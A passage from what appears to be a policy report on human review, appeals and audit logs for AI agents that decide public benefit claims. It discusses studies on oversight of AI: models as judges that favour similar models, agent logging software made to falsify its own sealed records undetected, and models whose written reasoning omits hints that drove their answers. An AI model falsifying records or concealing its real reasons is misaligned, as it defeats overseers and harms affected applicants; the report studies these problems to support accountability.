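Reviewers can also pass on a system's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between job applicants with and without simulated AI recommendations. Without the recommendations, people chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. In a 2025 experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues for the European Commission's research centre, 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring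 and lending decisions, and were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

People may defer to human advisers at least as much as to machines, though. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed advice from an algorithm no more than the same advice from a human expert. If that holds generally, replacing the agent's recommendation with a colleague's would not make the clerk more careful. She might do better if she had to form her own view before seeing any recommendation.

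The most encouraging evidence comes from real decisions about child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible abuse or neglect see a risk score from a statistical model before deciding whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff had information the score did not reflect, such as what the caller had just told them.

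Studies of American bail hearings disagree about whether judges make better decisions than algorithms. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. But *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial in Wisconsin and found that replacing the judge with a risk score, or with a language model, would have made decisions about cash bail less accurate. Showing the judge the score did not make them more accurate.

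*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments, helps reconcile these results. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when the people were better than the AI, and to hurt when they were worse. So a reviewer is most valuable when she has information that the system lacks. A hardship fund officer who reads only the agent's summary has little reason to disagree with it, but if she phones the applicant, she may learn about the call to the landlord.

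### Ninety seconds and no file

Some organisations give reviewers too little time to find mistakes. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Fairly simple software had compared each diagnosis with a list of approved tests and treatments, and the doctors signed off on rejecting the mismatches in batches. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payments and didn't deny anyone care, because it took place after treatment.

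Reviewers also need to be free to disagree. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary told staff to keep patients' time in rehabilitation within 1% of the length the company's software predicted. If the software predicted 20 days, one extra day would miss that target. Such employees may be formally allowed to override the software but risk their jobs if they do so often.

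From 2014, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil rights group. They cited lack of time and fear of having to justify themselves to their supervisors. Accurate scoring probably doesn't explain the low rate, because a score based on 24 questions is unlikely to be right about a person's prospects more than 99% of the time.

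Even a little extra work can discourage reviewers from correcting mistakes. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025) asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions in an image-labelling task. Participants who had to correct mistakes as well as flag them accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. Many offices create the same incentive by letting a clerk approve a refusal with one click but requiring a written explanation to reverse it.

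Proper review may cost less than deployers fear. If the hardship fund's officers spent 15 minutes on each of the 20,000 refusals instead of 90 seconds, the work would take 5,000 hours a year, or about three full-time officials. At $50 an hour, each file would cost $12.50 to review. If the reviewers found 1,000 of the 3,000 wrong refusals, it would be worth spending up to $200 a file. At $12.50 a file, they would need to find only about 63 to justify the cost.

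However, the reviewers will also make mistakes. If they wrongly reversed 5% of the 17,000 correct refusals, 850 people would receive money they were not entitled to. The city should therefore check reversals as well as approvals, and it should never set a target for raising or lowering the override rate.

### Can another model do the reviewing?

A second AI system could read every refusal at little cost and without getting tired, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, unrelated mistakes would match only about a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

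If a second model correctly identified 90% of wrong refusals in a general test, the city would expect it to catch 2,700 of the agent's 3,000. But in the earlier example, 2,000 of those refusals happened because the agent overlooked telephone calls. If the second model overlooks them too, it can catch at most 900. The city would think it had fixed most of the problem, even though every applicant who had relied on the telephone would still be refused.

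A model may also be lenient when it judges answers like its own. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled theirs. A city could reduce this risk by asking the second model to list every fact in the applicant's letter that the refusal fails to mention, rather than asking it whether the refusal is right. An official could then check the list. This seems promising for missed telephone calls, but it would need testing on real files.

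In 2024 Nevada agreed to use a Google language model in unemployment appeals. The model would read hearing transcripts and draft rulings for human referees, which officials hoped would cut drafting from several hours to a few minutes. The referee would still make the decision and could reject the draft. But a referee may notice while writing a ruling that the evidence does not support it, and one who only checks a fluent draft may follow it, as the radiologists did.

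AI may be more useful to the people who appeal. In GAO's analysis, claimants with a representative, such as a lawyer or relative, received benefits at nearly three times the rate of those without one. Some of that gap probably exists because lawyers choose strong cases. But if help with the paperwork explains even part of it, cheap help from AI could matter a lot to someone disputing $600.

Shin, Kim and Shin, in *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, analysed more than a million complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. People whose complaints showed signs of AI writing were more likely to obtain relief from the company. These people may differ from other complainants, but AI-edited complaints also did better in the researchers' experiments. Clearer writing can help a reviewer see a good case, but it could also make a bad one more persuasive.

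A helper can also give bad advice. Ho and colleagues mention New York City's official chatbot, which wrongly told landlords they could reject tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers. A tenant who believed that answer might never complain. If the helper runs on the same model as the agent, it may leave the telephone call out of the appeal letter for the same reason the agent ignored it.

Widespread help with appeals would add to reviewers' workload. If people appealed half of all Medicare Advantage denials, insurers would face about 2 million appeals a year instead of roughly 470,000. They could hire more reviewers, deny fewer requests or automate the appeals. Caputo argues that AI could also help with review by letting courts and the public examine large sets of government records at far lower cost than before. This is a proposal rather than a finding, and it requires the agency to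 hand over the records.

### Do appeals teach the agency?

The number of reversals may understate the value of appeals. If an agency learns from each case it loses, a few appeals can protect many people who never appeal, especially where one new instruction would correct an AI agent's repeated mistake. An appeal rate of 11.5% could then be enough.

The Medicare Advantage figures give this argument little support. If insurers had learned from their reversals, they should have stopped issuing the kinds of denial they often reversed, and the reversal rate should have fallen. Instead, it stayed above 80% for six years. The share of requests they denied fell from 7.4% in 2022 to 6.4% in 2023, then rose to 7.7% in 2024.

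This test is inconclusive because insurers may have corrected some mistakes while making new ones, or doctors may have kept forgetting the same documents. The federal data don't show which treatments the denials concerned, so outsiders can't tell whether the same mistake recurs. KFF also describes some improvements. Insurers have dropped approval requirements for some services, and some exempt doctors whose requests they nearly always approve. But insurers made these changes amid pressure from regulators and the public, and the exemptions depend on a doctor's record of approvals, not on appeals.

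Insurers also have a financial reason not to learn from their mistakes. At the 2024 rates, they reverse about 93 of every 1,000 denials. Each of the other 907 may save the insurer money, whether or not it was right. An insurer that stopped making a common mistake would have to pay for patients who would not have appealed, much as Robodebt's officials would have had to give up debts that nobody had challenged.

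The Social Security Administration has less reason to resist, and its judges became somewhat more consistent. The 46-point gap is an estimate for the whole period, and the gap narrowed by 5 points between 2007 and 2015. But officials credited training and the agency's own quality checks, not lessons from appeals. GAO found that the agency spent at least $11 million on those checks in 2016 but had never evaluated which of them worked. It also found that the agency cut back two of the five checks that year to move staff to the backlog. The differences between judges have remained a concern, and the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) examined them again at Congress's request.

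Online platforms could learn more easily, since they can change a rule or a software threshold for everyone at once. Eder and colleagues argue that platforms should use the dispute bodies' rulings to make such changes. For example, Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with platforms in 65% of the cases it reviewed about posts removed under rules on restricted goods, which suggests that platforms apply those rules too strictly. But a default ruling doesn't show whether the platform misapplied a rule, because nobody has looked at the post. And a platform that doesn't restore the account of the person who won is unlikely to look for others in the same position.

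So agencies can learn from appeals, but there is little sign that they do so reliably when it costs them money. A city that changed its agent's instructions after one woman's case could measure the effect fairly quickly, but only if it had kept the letters. It would run the agent again on every old application that mentioned a telephone call and count how many refusals became awards.

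## What must an audit log contain for a decision to be reviewable?

An audit log is a record of what a system received, did and decided, kept for others to examine later. The city needs one to rerun old applications after correcting its agent, and a reviewer needs one to find out how the agent came to refuse the woman who had telephoned her landlord. The log should contain what that reviewer needs to establish what the agent knew, which rules it applied, what it did, what else it could have done, and who authorised it.

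### From the reviewer's questions to the log

The log must contain the full text that the software passed to the language model, so that reviewers can see what information the agent had. A list of file names is not enough, because software often shortens long files or passes on only extracts. If the software had cut the woman's covering letter, the city would need to repair the software. If the model had received the whole letter and still overlooked the telephone call mentioned in it, the city would need to change the instructions or the model.

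The ordinance, the staff guidance, the agent's instructions and the model can all change on different days, so the log must record the exact version of each. The model's trade name is not enough to identify its version. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that suppliers may replace a model with a new version under the same name without telling customers.

The agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to other software to look something up, send a message or make a payment. The log should record each request and its reply. If the rent database returned another tenant's account, the reviewer will see the mistake in that reply and probably nowhere else.

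Reviewers also need to know which options the agent had. For example, human examiners must use eCAT, a US Social Security Administration tool, when they first decide a disability claim. It is a fixed series of screens, not an AI agent. It takes the examiner through the five steps in the regulations and produces the explanation that judges later read. Talbert (2026) argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that if the screens leave no room for a lawful line of reasoning, the explanation will omit it, and a judge cannot tell whether the examiner rejected that reasoning or never had the chance to consider it.

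In one update, the agency configured eCAT to stop examiners from mistakenly applying a particular vocational rule. That may have been a sensible correction, and Talbert gives no figures for its effect on claimants. In a stronger example, Immigration and Customs Enforcement changed its risk assessment tool so that the tool could no longer recommend release. Talbert cites an estimate that this cut releases by half. Someone who read only the individual files would have seen many recommendations to detain people and no sign that the software had stopped offering release as an option.

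Finally, the log must show who gave the agent its authority and whether anyone approved the particular decision. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an imaginary firm that claims a person approves every external email. The agent's log contains a confirmation for one email, but the separate server that issues permissions has none. Zhao counts this as a breach of the firm's policy, because an approval should name the exact recipient and attachment and come from a record that the agent does not write. By the same standard, a clerk's approval of a refusal should name the case and the outcome, and the agent should be unable to create that approval.

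A log of the woman's refusal might look like this:

| Time, 12 May 2026 | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Case 4417 opened. Authority: the director's order of 2 March, which lets the agent grant, refuse or cut payments of up to $600 a month | Case system |
| 09:14:03 | Rules in force: ordinance as amended in January; staff guidance version 7; agent instructions version 14 (full texts attached) | Case system |
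| 09:14:03 | Options open: grant any amount up to $600; refuse; email the applicant a question; refer to an official | Case system |
| 09:14:05 | Passed to the model in full: application form, covering letter, three payslips | Agent software |
| 09:14:06 | Exact model version, settings and random seed; copy of everything received and returned | Model supplier |
| 09:14:11 | Tool call: rent account for the applicant's address. Reply: two months owed | Rent database |
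| 09:14:38 | Findings: resident, yes; serious hardship, yes; reasonable efforts, no. Reason: "No request to the landlord for a payment plan." Full reasoning attached | Agent software |
| 09:14:39 | Decision: refuse. No question sent, no referral, no human approval required | Agent software |
| 09:14:52 | Refusal letter sent by email, with reasons, a statement that an AI agent decided, and instructions for appeal (copy attached) | Mail server |

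With the attachments, a second official could find the error in minutes. The letter mentions a telephone call to the landlord, and the finding contradicts the letter even though the model received it. The official would also see from the log that the agent could have emailed the woman a question but didn't. If version 14 of the instructions had required the agent to ignore efforts that applicants could not document, the official would know that the city had caused the mistake and could look for every refusal since that version took effect.

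### Why a log should have more than one writer

Records like these can look more reliable than they are. From 1999, Britain's Post Office installed Horizon, a conventional accounting system with no AI, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran it responsible. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, about 700 of them prosecuted by the Post Office itself.

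The law of evidence made these cases hard to defend. Until 2000, a prosecutor in England who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. A sub-postmaster could say that the figures were wrong, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence of faults. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, had repeatedly called the helpline about shortfalls. He represented himself when the Post Office sued him, lost in 2007, and went bankrupt owing about £26,000 for the shortfall and £321,000 in costs.

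A detailed log helps little if the accused person cannot see it, or if courts presume that a summary of it is right. In 2019 a High Court judge found that faults in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's records remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. Fujitsu had kept more detailed audit data, but the Post Office had often failed to obtain it before prosecuting sub-postmasters. The Court of Appeal began quashing convictions in large numbers in 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024.

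Engineers can make later changes to a log easy to detect, usually by using a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. If someone alters a single letter in the file, the hash changes. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If the city changed the finding recorded at 09:14:38, that entry's hash would no longer match the copy in the next entry.

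But the city could rewrite that entry and recompute every later one, and the new chain would look valid. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a logging system for agents, therefore recommends regularly storing the latest hash somewhere the operator cannot change it. The city might send it to the state auditor each night. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a log that stays within the operator's control may reveal tampering, but people still have to trust the operator.

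A related method fixes the rules in advance. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) proposes that agencies publish cryptographic commitments to their rules. The city would compute a short code from its instructions and a secret key, and publish only the code, from which nobody could work out the instructions. If a court later ordered the city to reveal the instructions and the key, anyone could check that they matched the published code, so the city could not substitute a milder version written after the lawsuit began.

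These methods protect what someone put into the log or the envelope but do not prove that it was true or complete. A commitment alone also does not prove that the agent used those instructions, and the city could refuse to open it. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could then assume the worst about the contents, much as the French judges did in the Barel case.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested whether a sealed log is reliable when it is written by the software that runs a model and passes on its tool calls, as is usually the case. They made one such program falsify its own records in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the model in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The hash chain passed every check in all 28 runs because the program had sealed the false records as it wrote them. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none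 that let an outsider check the record without trusting the software that wrote it.

Carefully reading a record is not a reliable way to tell whether it has been altered. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records. One leading model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones, while human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%. The researchers also compared records with a separate ledger of everything that had passed between the software and the model. On a set of runs for which they had fixed the rules beforehand, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The agents in these tests wrote computer code and did not decide about people, but the result should apply equally to a benefit agency, because a reviewer can detect a missing entry only by comparing the record with another one.

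The hardship fund could easily get a second record. In the sample log, the model supplier and the mail server write their own entries, and an auditor could get those directly from the supplier and the server's operator. The applicant could be a third source if the city emailed her a receipt with copies of everything she had submitted. The city could not then claim that her covering letter had never arrived.

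Some records will still be missing. Zhao thinks an auditor should then report that the question is undecidable, because a missing approval record doesn't prove that nobody approved. That is right for an auditor who wants to know what happened, but a tribunal that has to decide the case could hold the missing record against the city.

### Running the agent again

A reviewer can enter the same data into the same version of a rules engine and expect the same answer, but a language-model agent may give a different answer when run again on the same data. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, trace this variation to several sources. A language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually picks one by a random draw. In an agent, one different word can change the action, for instance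 from refusing an application to emailing the applicant a question.

Recording the random seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices, solves part of the problem. The operator can also turn random choice off so that the software always picks the most probable next word. But suppliers process many customers' requests together, and the batch size can slightly change the arithmetic. If two words are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ. *Stochastic CHAOS* cites tests in which accuracy on the same tasks varied by double-digit percentages between runs, even with random choice turned off.

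Other differences come from outside the model. By the time of the appeal, the rent database may show three months owed instead of two, so a faithful rerun has to use the stored reply rather than a new lookup. The supplier may also have withdrawn the model, unless the city's contract requires it to keep the old version available.

Engineers can remove much of the variation within the model. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes work published in September 2025 by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that made a model's output exactly repeatable but slower to generate. A government buying an agent for decisions about people could reasonably require exact repeatability for reviews, even if it accepted faster, less repeatable processing for everyday use.

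Variation between reruns can be useful evidence. Suppose a reviewer runs the woman's stored file 100 times and the agent grants a payment in 45 of them. The refusal then depended largely on chance, which the city would find hard to defend. Such variation is most likely in close cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that technical variation hardly affected words whose probability was near 0 or 1, but had a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Even 100 refusals would not show that the agent was right, since it might miss the telephone call every time.

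### Do the stated reasons match the real ones?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that text reliably showed what led to the answer, it would give reviewers a kind of evidence they never get from a human official. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, hopes that monitoring this reasoning, together with other methods, could give a fuller guarantee of legitimacy than human agencies offer.

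Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer. They ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably made the difference, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In tests from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

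*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with 12 openly available models, which acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. The model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, though answers are shorter, which may explain some of the gap. Three methods of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

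According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models trained to reason at length are more faithful in this sense than other models, but far from perfect. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be more reliable when the model needs it to work out the answer, and that models sometimes keep writing reasons long after they have settled on an answer. An agent may not need much reasoning to decide whether a person's efforts were "reasonable", so its written reasons for that finding could be among the less reliable ones.

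For the hardship fund, the equivalent of a hint might be a caseworker's old note that the woman "always has an excuse". The agent could refuse her because of the note and write a letter that mentions only the landlord. The city should log the full reasoning as well as the letter, although some suppliers give customers only a summary of the reasoning. A reviewer should treat the reasoning as a lead, because neither it nor the letter proves what caused the refusal.

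Rerunning the stored file with one fact changed gives better evidence. *Position* (2026) describes a test in which researchers change the factor cited as decisive in the model's reasoning and see whether the answer changes as that reasoning implies. If the agent still refused after the reviewer added a written request to the landlord, the missing request was probably not the real reason, or not the only one. She could then rerun the file without the caseworker's note.

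Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that these "what if" explanations are poor at exposing errors in data. If the agent told a man that he would have received money had he owed more rent, he still wouldn't know that it had looked up his neighbour's account. They suggest letting people try a limited number of changes themselves. The man would also need to see what the database returned, which is another reason to log it.

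### Checking decisions that nobody appealed

Most people who receive a wrong refusal never appeal, but an auditor with access to the log can check their cases anyway. Suppose she draws 300 decisions at random and finds no errors. If 1% of all decisions were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

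In a fund that makes 100,000 decisions a year, an error rate just under 1% still means nearly 1,000 mistakes. The 1% limit also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If she notices only half, a clean sample shows only that the rate is below about 2%.

The sample also reveals little about small groups. A group that makes up 2% of cases contributes about six of the 300. Even if the agent decided all six correctly, it could be wrong about that group as much as 39% of the time, at the same level of confidence. The sample is more likely than not to include nobody from a group of 200 people in 100,000.

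The agent in the earlier example wrongly refused all 2,000 applicants who had relied on telephone calls, who also made up 2% of cases. A random sample of 300 cases would contain about six of these refusals, and an alert auditor might notice what they had in common. She would do better to sample only refusals. Of the fund's 20,000 refusals, 3,000 were wrong, so a sample of 300 should include about 45 mistakes, 30 of them involving applicants who relied on telephone calls. At 15 minutes a file and $50 an hour, the check would cost $3,750. To test a suspicion about a smaller group, such as people who write in Somali, she could draw a separate sample from that group if she can identify them from the log.

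The city should not choose the sample, because it could keep drawing until it got a flattering one. Kroll and colleagues suggest public sources of randomness, such as dice or lottery balls, for automated decisions that involve chance, and an auditor could pick files the same way. She should draw them from an independent list of applications received, such as the mail server's, because the agent's list of decisions would omit applications it never opened. She should also phone some of the applicants, because a log can contain only facts that reached the system.

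### How long to keep it, and who may see it

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems, including those used for public benefits, be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. But the Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, so a benefit agency could comply without keeping every field in the sample log.

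Articles 19 and 26(6) of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. For systems on the high-risk list, these duties apply from December 2027. Six months may be long enough for one prompt appeal, but it is too short for finding a pattern. Michigan's review of its computer's fraud findings went back about three years. A deployer should keep the log at least until the last deadline for challenging the decision or suing over it.

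Technical standards may fill in some of the missing detail. Zhao reports that an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft by September 2026, and that a European one was awaiting approval. *AUDITA* (2026) describes a separate draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. This draft covers hash-chained agent records that match Article 12, but it has only one writer, so it would not solve the problem Dai and colleagues found.

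Keeping logs for a long time conflicts with privacy. The sample log contains payslips, debts and a personal letter, and European data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. An auditor checking for bias may also need to know applicants' ethnicity or health, which the city might otherwise never have recorded.

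Encryption can ease this conflict. In the system that *aiAuthZ* describes, the hash chain covers the decisions and the hashes of the documents, while the encrypted documents are stored separately. When the retention period ends, the operator makes the documents permanently unreadable and records that it has done so. Anyone can still verify the chain, but without the documents a reviewer cannot reopen the case on its merits. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) explains that an agency that deletes whole entries must keep enough of their hashes to connect the chain, or accept that nobody can check the set of entries from before a certain date.

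Suppliers may object that a full log exposes trade secrets. As with explanations under the GDPR, a court or regulator could see the sensitive parts and decide what to pass on. Kroll and colleagues also propose zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agency prove mathematically that a committed rule, applied to committed data, gave the stated result without revealing the rule or the data. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a similar system for cases where even the law is secret. Such proofs suit a rules engine better than a large language model, for which they can require a great deal of computation. They would also show only that the agent followed its instructions, so an agent that correctly followed a bad instruction would pass.

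Some secrecy is justified. Kroll and colleagues give the example of tax audits, where fully disclosing how returns are chosen would help cheats avoid detection. The hardship fund has a much weaker case for hiding its instructions on "reasonable efforts". If the city published them, a few people might falsely claim to have telephoned their landlords, but an official could check by ringing the landlord.

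## Who answers for a decision that cannot be appealed?

Suppose the log shows exactly how the hardship fund's agent overlooked the woman's phone call, but the city offers no appeal. She can still ask a court to rule the whole scheme unlawful, sue for damages, join a class action, or complain to an ombudsman or a politician. Most of the evidence on these routes comes from cases that didn't involve AI agents, such as Robodebt, where software applied fixed rules, and the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal, where officials made the decisions.

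### What she can still try

Courts can usually rule on whether a scheme is lawful even if it provides no right of appeal. In *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, Conticelli imagines a restaurant owner who applies for pandemic aid on a government website. A page tells her she does not qualify but gives no reasons, and she cannot correct or resubmit the form. Conticelli thinks a court or the agency could probably review such a refusal, because the owner received neither reasons nor a hearing.

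If the woman won a case like this, the city might have to suspend the agent or rewrite its instructions. That would mainly help later applicants. She might get a new decision, but the court would not normally pay her for the months she had gone without the money.

She has to sue for damages to get that. The U.S. Supreme Court held in Monell v. Department of Social Services (1978) that a city is liable for violating someone's federal rights only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. The agent's written instructions would probably count as a policy, but its misreading of one letter might not. She may not have a federal right to the money anyway, since the fund "may" pay her but doesn't have to. If she sues the fund's director personally, the director can claim qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established.

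To win a negligence claim under state law, the woman would have to prove fault. If 3% of the agent's decisions are wrong refusals, compared with 5% of caseworkers' decisions in the past, the city can argue that it acted carefully. Courts also restrict negligence claims by people who have lost only money. Many governments also keep their immunity for discretionary policy choices, and the US federal government keeps it even when officials abuse that discretion. A city with similar protection could invoke it to defend its decision to use the agent and how it wrote the agent's instructions, which are the choices the woman most needs to challenge.

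She would also need the instructions, test results and error rates as evidence, but the supplier may call them trade secrets. A judge can let her lawyer and an expert see them in confidence, but someone has to pay the expert. Conticelli finds that countries still differ on how to balance openness against intellectual property when a private company wrote the algorithm.

No lawyer would do all this for a $4,000 loss. But if the 2,000 applicants who had relied on telephone calls sued together, $8 million would be at stake. American courts allow a class action only if the members' claims have something important in common. In Wal-Mart v. Dukes (2011), the Supreme Court stopped about 1.5 million women from suing Walmart together for discrimination, because local managers had discretion over pay and promotion. An AI agent could make a class action easier, since one model with one set of instructions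 refused everyone. But the 2,000 people would first have to discover that they had the same problem.

An ombudsman could look for that pattern without asking her to prove anything, but could only recommend payment. In March 2024 Britain's parliamentary ombudsman recommended compensation for women whom the government had not properly told about a rise in their pension age, and the government refused to pay. A legislative inquiry can compel witnesses to testify and can embarrass a government into setting up a compensation scheme. The scheme may pay people who could never have proved fault in court.

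### What Robodebt's victims received

The Australian government refunded most of the money in late 2020. The first class action settlement followed in June 2021, and people received their payments in September 2022, according to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*. The payments were about the same as the interest people could have earned on the money they had repaid. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* puts this compensation at 112 million Australian dollars for 400,000 people, an average of $280 each.

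That settlement came before the royal commission, which uncovered much more about what officials had known. Their knowledge matters legally because one of the main claims against them, misfeasance in public office, requires proof that they knew they were exceeding their powers or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. The claimants' lawyers appealed in September 2024, and the government agreed to pay another $475 million. The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

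SBS reported that about 125,000 people had registered for a share, which works out at an average of $3,800 each. People who chose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027, but those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, almost 12 years after the scheme's full launch.

Most people affected by Robodebt will get nothing from the second settlement. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* reports that the scheme affected more than 440,000 people, and only those who registered in time can claim. Administering the settlement may cost up to $60 million, or $480 per registered claimant. That is tolerable for the average payment of $3,800, but it would use up most of a $600 claim.

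The government also had to promise legislation so that the compensation would not count as income and reduce people's benefits, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

### A flat payment or an exact one

Within days of the first parliamentary inquiry's report in December 2020, the Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim, leaving the full assessment of each case for later. About 69,000 people applied and the government recognised more than 43,000, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). It also dealt with these parents' debts. By February 2026, more than six years after the Council of State had abandoned the all-or-nothing rule, all of them had received the result of a full assessment, but about 7,400 were still contesting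 theirs.

A flat payment spares people from proving their losses, but it can also go to the wrong people. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. At €30,000 each, they would have received at least €600 million. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings and that the mistakes delayed help for real victims. The ministry will not ask for the money back.

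Parents who lost more, such as a home or a job, have to make a further claim. By March 2026 about 19,000 had done so and 3,300 had received compensation, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). Some 9,000 were waiting for a committee that assesses actual losses, and at its existing pace the committee would have taken 15 years to clear the queue. The government urged them to switch to two quicker routes that use standard amounts. But in September one of these routes was handling about 300 claims a month and needed to reach 675 to meet the government's target for the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

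Courts are still deciding who else the state must compensate. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the Dutch state liable for harm to the children of a mother whom the tax office had pursued over eight benefit years. The childcare-benefit rules protect the parent who applies, not her children. But the court found that the state should have foreseen what its demands would do to this family and taken the children's interests into account, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. The court called the case exceptional, so other children will have to prove their own cases.

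### What happened to the officials

The royal commission into Robodebt referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in July 2023. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* identifies them as five officials and Scott Morrison, a former prime minister who was social services minister when the scheme began. *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission* (Robertson, 2025) recounts that the NACC at first decided not to investigate because it thought an investigation would add nothing of public value. The NACC began investigating in April 2025 and published its findings in March 2026.

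The NACC found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled another department in 2015 while that department was preparing the proposal for cabinet, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. The NACC made no corruption finding against the other four, including Morrison. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions made during its investigation could not be used in a criminal trial. Compelling people to answer questions can therefore establish what happened but leave prosecutors with little usable evidence.

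A separate inquiry found that 12 current and former public servants had breached the service's code of conduct 97 times. According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Inquiry outcomes*, the recommended sanctions were demotions for two people, a pay cut for one, fines for three and reprimands for five, with some people receiving more than one. Several of those who had left might have faced dismissal if they had stayed. But the commission had no power to sanction them, and they have to disclose the breach only if asked when they seek government work in the next five years.

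Dutch prosecutors announced in January 2021 that they would not open a criminal investigation. Parents asked an appeal court in The Hague to order one. In July 2022 the court found a reasonable suspicion that the tax office had discriminated while using a register of suspected fraud between 2013 and 2019. But it refused to order an investigation because the tax office was immune from prosecution, according to a letter to parliament in Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official gazette. The court held that officials in principle share this immunity, Taxence reported. Prosecutors thought an official would lose it only by acting for personal gain, and they had found no sign of that.

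### The airline's chatbot and the hiring software

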